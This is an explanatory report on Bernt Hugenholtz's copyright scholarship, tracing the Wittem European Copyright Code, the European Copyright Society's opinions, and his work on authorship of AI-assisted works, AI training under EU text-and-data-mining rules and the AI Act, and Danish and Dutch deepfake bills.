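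The European Copyright Code appeared in April 2010 and has only 28 articles. It protects any expression in literature, art or science that is its author's own intellectual creation, but not facts, ideas or official documents. For factual and functional works, the drafters were willing to give weight to skill and labour. The Court of Justice was stricter in 2012, when it held that skill and labour alone are not enough for protection.

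Hugenholtz drafted the chapter on authorship and ownership, which echoes his old complaint about publishers' contracts. It defines the author as the person or group who created the work. Authors can transfer their economic rights, but only in writing. If the contract does not properly specify the payment, territory, kind of use and duration, the publisher gets only the rights that the contract's purpose requires. An employer normally receives the economic rights in what employees make at work, while someone who commissions a work may use it only for the evident purpose of the commission.

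Moral rights protect an author's personal tie to a work. In the Code, they let authors decide on first publication, receive credit and object to changes that harm their reputation. An author can agree not to use these rights, but only for particular uses and when fully informed. The economic rights cover copying, distribution, rental, communication to the public and adaptation, but not temporary copies with no economic importance of their own. The members agreed that the current term of the economic rights, the author's life plus seventy years, was too long, but could not agree on a better one, so they printed an empty space between brackets in place of a figure.

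The limitations on copyright are the most original part of the Code. It groups them by purpose: uses with little economic significance, such as back-up copies; free expression, such as quotation and parody; social and cultural aims, such as teaching and private copying; and competition, such as taking software apart to see how it works. Some of these uses are free and others require payment. Article 5.5 permits any other use that is "comparable" to a listed one.

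Suppose a new online service shows short extracts from books. A court would first look for the listed use that the service most resembles, perhaps quotation. In that case, the books would have to be lawfully published and the extracts no longer than their purpose justifies. The court would then apply the last two parts of the three-step test by asking whether the service conflicts with normal sales or unreasonably harms the rightholder. If the closest listed use required payment, the new one would too. The court could not combine conditions from different listed uses to create a further exception. American fair use is looser because a court doesn't have to start from a listed use.

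Jane Ginsburg, a Columbia law professor, published a long criticism of the Code in 2011. Hugenholtz replied that she had overlooked that the group never meant the Code to be complete. His reply is partly fair, but the gaps are large. The Code has no rules on joint authorship, enforcement or neighbouring rights, so it would not have settled the dispute over sound recordings. Others found it too timid for a group of independent scholars, and too much the work of lawyers alone. Excluding industry protected the drafters from lobbying, but it also meant that nobody had tested the text against the objections of those who would oppose it in Brussels.

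The EU has not enacted the Code. In 2011 the Commission raised the idea of merging its copyright directives into a "European Copyright Code" and creating an optional EU-wide copyright alongside the national ones, but neither exists. The Court of Justice has extended the same test of originality that the Code uses to works in general, but both took the test from existing directives, so the Code deserves little credit for the Court's approach. Hugenholtz still called the gradual convergence of national laws *The Creeping Unification of Copyright in Europe* in the title of a 2019 chapter.

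### The European Copyright Society

In January 2012, at the end of a conference on the first ten years of the 2001 directive, a group of scholars launched the European Copyright Society. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Ten years InfoSoc*, they wanted to make up for the weaknesses of EU lawmaking by giving independent scholars a voice. Hugenholtz joined the five-member board with Bently and Reto Hilty, who had both helped draft the Wittem Code, and with Séverine Dusollier and Christophe Geiger. They planned to add fifteen more members.

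The European Copyright Society states that no interested party funds or instructs it. Its members write its opinions and submissions themselves. A few named members, including Bently and Dusollier, prepared its *Answer to the EC Consultation* (2014) on the Commission's review of the copyright rules, and the response went out under the Society's name.

An early opinion dealt with hyperlinks. Swedish journalists had sued a company whose website linked to their freely available newspaper articles, and a Swedish court asked the Court of Justice whether a link "communicates" the work to the public, which would require permission. In its *Opinion on The Reference to the CJEU in Case C-466/12 Svensson* (2013), the Society argued that a link does not. Its answer was "a resounding no", according to the University of Oxford's *European Copyright Society Opinion on the Reference to the Court of Justice*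 (2013).

In February 2014 the Court agreed that the links needed no permission, but on narrower grounds. It treated a link as an act of communication that needs no permission when the work is already open to all internet users, because the link reaches no new public. Because this reasoning kept links within copyright law, the Court could hold in 2016 that linking to a pirated copy can infringe copyright if the person who posts the link knows, or ought to know, that the copy is illegal.

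Rightholders have challenged the Society too. In 2015 it gave an opinion in *Reprobel*, a Belgian case about who should receive compensation for photocopying. IFRRO (2015), the international federation of organisations that collect this compensation, replied that both authors and publishers had been entitled to a share for more than forty years. The Court held that a country could not give part of the authors' compensation to publishers who had no duty to let authors benefit from it. In 2019 the EU legislature allowed countries to give publishers a share again.

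Hugenholtz also took part in one American case on his own, the HathiTrust lawsuit. His 2012 declaration opposed a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial. That October the judge ruled for HathiTrust and found that scanning library books was fair use.

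## How did AI enter his research, and what has he concluded?

AI became a main subject of Hugenholtz's work in early 2019, when the European Commission asked IViR whether AI created problems for copyright and patent law. IViR carried out the study with the Joint Institute for Innovation Policy, and the Commission published it on 25 November 2020. Hugenholtz, Quintais and Gervais (2020) summarised the copyright part in *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. They thought existing concepts were flexible enough and that the EU had no immediate need to change the law.

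The Commission had been in a dispute with Hugenholtz over sound recordings, but it agreed with this study. In its IP Action Plan, published the same day, it cited the study and called the EU's framework "broadly suitable" for AI-assisted inventions and creations.

The study assumed that fully autonomous creation by AI did not exist and would not in the foreseeable future, so it treated AI systems as tools that people use.

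### When is AI-assisted output a work?

Some scholars believed that people had lost control of the creative process and that AI output could therefore have no copyright. Hugenholtz and his IViR colleague João Pedro Quintais looked instead at what the human being still did. In 2021 they published an updated version of the copyright analysis, *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, by Hugenholtz and Quintais, with a four-step test drawn from the case law of the Court of Justice:

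1. The output is a production in the literary, scientific or artistic domain. Most AI text, images and music pass easily, and it is uncertain whether EU law has this requirement at all.
2. It results from human intellectual effort. This rules out a butterfly's wings, and anything an AI system makes entirely by itself.
3. A person made creative choices in producing it.
4. The output expresses those choices. The author needs only a general conception of the result, so unplanned details do no harm, any more than stray drips do in a painting.

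Nearly every real dispute would be about the last two steps. For these they relied on *Painer*, a 2011 case about a photographer's portraits. Although a camera produces the image, the Court found that a portrait photographer makes free choices at several points, such as when choosing the pose and lighting beforehand, framing the shot, and developing the photograph afterwards.

Hugenholtz and Quintais divided AI-assisted work in the same way. In the *conception* phase, someone decides on the genre, style, subject or plot. In the *execution* phase, a person or machine produces drafts. The *redaction* phase covers selecting, rewriting, cropping and finishing. AI has taken over much of the execution, but people usually still handle the other two phases and often go back and forth between them.

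The Next Rembrandt, a portrait in Rembrandt's style made with a neural network trained on his paintings, passes the test. Engineers, developers and art historians planned and produced it together, so they would be its co-authors. An unedited sports report written by an AI system would probably fail, because no one has made a creative choice about it. Hugenholtz and his co-authors noted that a sports report written by a person might fail too, since the facts leave so little room for creative choices.

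The author of a work made with an AI system is normally the user. A company that supplies an off-the-shelf system doesn't know what its customers will make with it, and it would lose customers if it claimed their copyrights. But a user who only pushes buttons is not an author, just as someone playing *Grand Theft Auto* is not the author of the footage.

When a computer-generated work has no human author, British and Irish law treat whoever arranged for its creation as the author, much as Hugenholtz had predicted in his dissertation. By 2021, he and Quintais thought such a rule was hard to reconcile with the EU's originality test.

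The test's weak point is how much creativity it demands. Hugenholtz and Quintais read *Painer* as suggesting that even a combination of fairly obvious choices could qualify, while the Dutch Supreme Court refuses to protect banal expression. They also argued that the creative process matters more than the act of expression. In December 2025, in the furniture cases *Mio* and *Konektra*, the Court of Justice told judges to look for creative choices in the object itself and said that the maker's intentions were not decisive. Hugenholtz has since published a case note on the judgment, according to IViR's publication list. The ruling does not exclude AI-assisted works, but it makes it harder to win a copyright claim by documenting how hard someone worked on one.

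Output that fails the test may still have some protection. The neighbouring rights of record producers, film producers and broadcasters require no human creativity, so a song without an author can be protected as a recording. The main gap in protection is for text, and Hugenholtz and colleagues thought lawmakers should fill it only if solid economic evidence showed that it did harm. The EU had created the database right without such evidence.

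Christophe Geiger, his former fellow board member at the European Copyright Society, admired the 2021 article. But in a 2022 review for Jotwell, he asked whether it is desirable to protect so much AI-assisted output, and how this would affect people who want to build on it. Hugenholtz and Quintais had deliberately set those questions aside. That was reasonable for a legal study, but the Commission used the study to decide that the law could stay as it was, which is a policy decision.

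### From one prompt to hundreds

Generative AI took up "barely a few footnotes" in the 2020 study. Then DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT appeared in the autumn of 2022, and people began to make pictures and texts by typing prompts. In *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, an essay for a *Chicago-Kent Law Review* symposium, Hugenholtz (2024) examined whether his three phases still worked.

A prompt belongs to the conception phase, and a single simple prompt is not enough for copyright protection. A Prague court reached that result in October 2023, in a test case that a local law firm brought. The firm had asked an AI for a picture of two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, with only their hands showing. The court found too little evidence of human authorship and said the prompt was at best an unprotected idea.

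The US Copyright Office went further in February 2023, when it refused to protect the Midjourney images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel, because it found too much distance between what the user asked for and what the machine produced. In its guidance a month later, the Office compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist. A user can ask for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, but the system determines the words and rhymes. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo had argued in 2019 that users who do not influence how the machine carries out their ideas cannot be authors. Daniel Gervais, who later worked on the Commission study with Hugenholtz, had also written that a machine's unpredictable choices do not produce the originality copyright requires.

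Hugenholtz accepts all this for a single prompt. But he thinks the Office caricatured how artists use these systems. Artists look at a draft, change the prompt, choose among the new drafts, and edit the one they chose. Each round narrows the gap between the prompt and the result. He cites *Zarya* and *Théâtre d'Opéra Spatial*, an image that took hundreds of prompts, as works that deserve full protection. A Beijing court had already protected an image whose maker had refined it in this way.

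In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office was not persuaded that repeated prompting earns a user copyright. It compared revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control. It does accept copyright in a person's own edits and in a creative arrangement of AI material. Both sides would therefore protect substantial redaction, so they disagree less than the essay suggests. The dice comparison is convincing when someone enters much the same prompt two hundred times and keeps the best picture. It works badly when the user can change one corner of an image without altering the rest, and the Office also leaves room for copyright in that case.

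Hugenholtz was also annoyed by the Office's rule that applicants must disclaim AI-generated material. He wrote that nobody asks photographers to disclaim what the camera did, and that phone cameras now use AI to compose the picture. The comparison is a good argument against the disclaimer rule, but it is weaker support for treating prompting as authorship, because a photographer usually sees roughly what the picture will show before taking it.

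Mark Lemley of Stanford raised another problem, which is that generative AI supplies the expression, traditionally the author's main contribution, while the user supplies only ideas, which copyright does not protect. Hugenholtz agreed that this puts pressure on the most important limit of copyright. He answered that expression has always had deeper layers than the words or brushstrokes, such as the storyline of a novel or the arrangement of a collection. The nineteenth-century German scholar Josef Kohler called this the "inner form" of a work, and Hugenholtz suggests that a long series of prompts can create it. This continues his dissertation's argument about form and content. A drawback is that a court must still decide when a set of instructions is detailed enough to create an inner form.

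For doubtful cases, where the user entered a few prompts and picked one of a handful of drafts, he proposes a narrow right. Copyright should cover only identical or very similar copies. He compares such images to Marcel Duchamp's ready-mades, ordinary objects like a urinal that Duchamp presented as art. The creative act was mostly in the idea, so protection can reach little beyond direct reproduction. Other artists lose almost nothing, since they can express the same idea in countless other ways. This partly answers Geiger because it limits the harm of each right, but it doesn't remove the nuisance of having millions of them.

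Lemley also worried about how to prove copying. Courts often infer it from similarity, but two people who enter similar prompts might get similar pictures. Hugenholtz replied that this is likely only with single prompts, whose output should have no copyright anyway. He guessed that the chance falls quickly towards zero with longer sequences of prompts, but added that he had not "done the math". Saved prompts could also help an innocent defendant prove independent creation. His reply is plausible for elaborate works but less safe for the thinly protected middle group, where the prompts are short and the pictures may well be alike.

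AI agents challenge his conclusions more than any of these objections do. An agent can take a one-sentence request, plan the work, write drafts, criticise them and deliver a finished product. Hugenholtz saw the beginning of this in 2024, when he noted that some models could write prompts for their users. He thought the human role would remain essential as long as the systems did not "spontaneously produce creative content".

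Somebody normally still asks an agent for something, so in that literal sense the assumption of 2020 still holds. But his test depends on creative choices, and the Prague case shows that asking is not enough. When an agent handles both the conception and the redaction, the person who gave the order has no better claim than the Prague law firm. The test still gives an answer, but that answer is "no copyright" much more often than he and Quintais expected when they wrote that producers would "in many cases" be protected. This also increases the temptation to lie about who the author is. The 2020 study had already warned that publishers might put a person's name on authorless output, because EU law presumes that the named person is the author.

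### Training and the AI Act

AI companies copy huge numbers of works to train their models. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), which allows copying for the automated analysis of works that the user can lawfully access. Under Article 4, rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights. Some German scholars argued that the exception could not cover AI training because the legislature had never considered it.

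In September 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training. Hugenholtz wrote a note on the judgment for the Dutch journal *Auteursrecht*. His February 2026 article in the same journal, *De AI-Verordening, de Code of Practice en het auteursrecht*, reported that the Hamburg court and a Munich court had both accepted that AI companies can rely on the copyright exception for text and data mining (Hugenholtz, 2026). The Munich court, ruling in a case that the German music society GEMA brought against OpenAI, held that the exception allows companies to analyse songs but does not let their models memorise them.

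Both courts referred to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Hugenholtz found only one rule in its 113 articles that deals directly with copyright. It requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs.

Hugenholtz stresses that having such a policy is different from complying with copyright. No policy could resolve every vague or contradictory detail of the law. Strictly speaking, nobody can comply with "EU copyright law", because most of it consists of directives that bind companies only through differing national laws. He reads the duty as one to adopt sensible precautions and carry them out in good faith. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with this duty, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But whether a company has infringed copyright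 does not depend on how good its policy is. Whether authors can go to court over the policy itself is disputed.

Most of the popular models come from companies that train them in the United States or elsewhere outside the EU, where European copyright does not normally apply. A recital in the AI Act's preamble nevertheless states that the duty applies wherever the training takes place. Hugenholtz discusses three readings:

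- Quintais argues that the recital has no force of its own, because nothing in the Act's articles supports it. The policy then has to cover only training to which EU copyright already applies.
- The German scholars Stieper and Denga, and the Commission official Giuseppe Abbamonte, treat the duty as a condition for selling in Europe. Providers would need a policy of following EU copyright rules wherever they train. This view appears to be gaining ground in Germany.
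- A middle reading requires providers to respect European opt-outs everywhere, but not the rest of EU copyright law.

Hugenholtz calls the middle reading pragmatic but concludes that the matter is uncertain. This reading is easy to comply with, since a web crawler can read the same opt-out signal from any country. The wording supports it less well, because a policy that must deal "in particular" with opt-outs would normally have to deal with other things too.

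The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the duty into five measures. Signatories promise to write down their policy, to avoid known pirate sites and not break technical locks, to obey machine-readable opt-outs, to prevent their models from reproducing training material unlawfully, and to handle complaints. When Hugenholtz wrote, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had signed, but Meta and xAI had not. He found the measure on output the most remarkable because it goes beyond the TDM rules. But the Code does not specify what a company should do when a complaint is justified, and he doubted that it would calm rightholders. Organisations of authors and performers had already attacked a draft. His doubt seems right, not least because none of the five measures requires companies to pay anyone.

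The Court of Justice now has its first generative AI case. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The publisher relies on the neighbouring right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers. Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general advising the Court on the case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that the TDM exception generally allows training. This matches the German judgments that Hugenholtz had reported, but in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar warned that some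 of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

Szpunar would let the chatbot's answers repeat facts freely and protect only the publisher's way of telling them. An answer can infringe if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if it follows the article so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The dolphin summary probably meets neither condition. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini had invented a pool, with measurements, that the article never mentioned.

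Szpunar would also hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has taken no credible measures against it. Hugenholtz had written that the Code's similar promise went further than EU copyright law, partly because the EU has not harmonised liability for other people's infringements. If the judges follow Szpunar, something close to that promise would become law, at least for press articles.

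Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google. An opt-out is little use to a publisher who fears disappearing from search results, and the Code only encourages search companies to prevent this. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Fernández Carballo (2026) discussed the case in *Beyond AI News Summaries* on 23 November.

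### Against a property right in one's own face

Denmark and the Netherlands have proposed a new neighbouring right against deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of a real person's face, voice or body. Everyone would have the right, not just performers, and it would last fifty years after death under the Danish bill and seventy under the Dutch one. Hugenholtz has opposed both plans, first in a Dutch law journal in February 2026 and then in English in his editorial *Deepfakes* (2026).

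He takes the danger of deepfakes seriously, but he argues that intellectual property rewards achievements, and people do not create their own faces. He also thinks a property right would have the wrong effect, because its purpose is to make things tradeable. People can withdraw their consent at any time under European data protection law, but a licence under the Dutch bill would be much harder to escape. He imagines technology companies buying up the deepfake rights of ordinary people and later selling imitations of the dead to their families.

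There is a reasonable case for the bills. An exclusive right is easy to invoke in court or in a takedown request to a platform. Actors and musicians could stop imitations that their present rights may not cover, and Hugenholtz concedes that there may be good reasons to protect performers better. The Dutch government also sees a business opportunity and mentions the digital shows of ABBA and Kiss. Hugenholtz takes this as a sign that the real aim is commercial. Ginsburg, whom he cites this time in support, wrote that the similar American NO FAKES bill would mainly help celebrities and the companies that license their images. The European Commission, in a letter to Denmark, also doubted that such a right fits the purpose of intellectual property.

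His argument about trade is stronger against the Dutch bill than against the Danish one, which requires strict consent for the general right and lets only performers transfer theirs. His alternative leaves a gap because EU data protection law does not cover the dead. That gap could justify some protection after death, but it would hardly justify seventy years.

In *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, Hugenholtz (2026) added a practical objection. Victims can already rely on portrait rights, data protection, tort law and criminal law, which a 2022 study for the Dutch justice ministry found sufficient. But victims have no way to enforce these protections against anonymous people in unknown countries. A new right might speed up some takedowns, but it would not help a victim find the person who made the deepfake.
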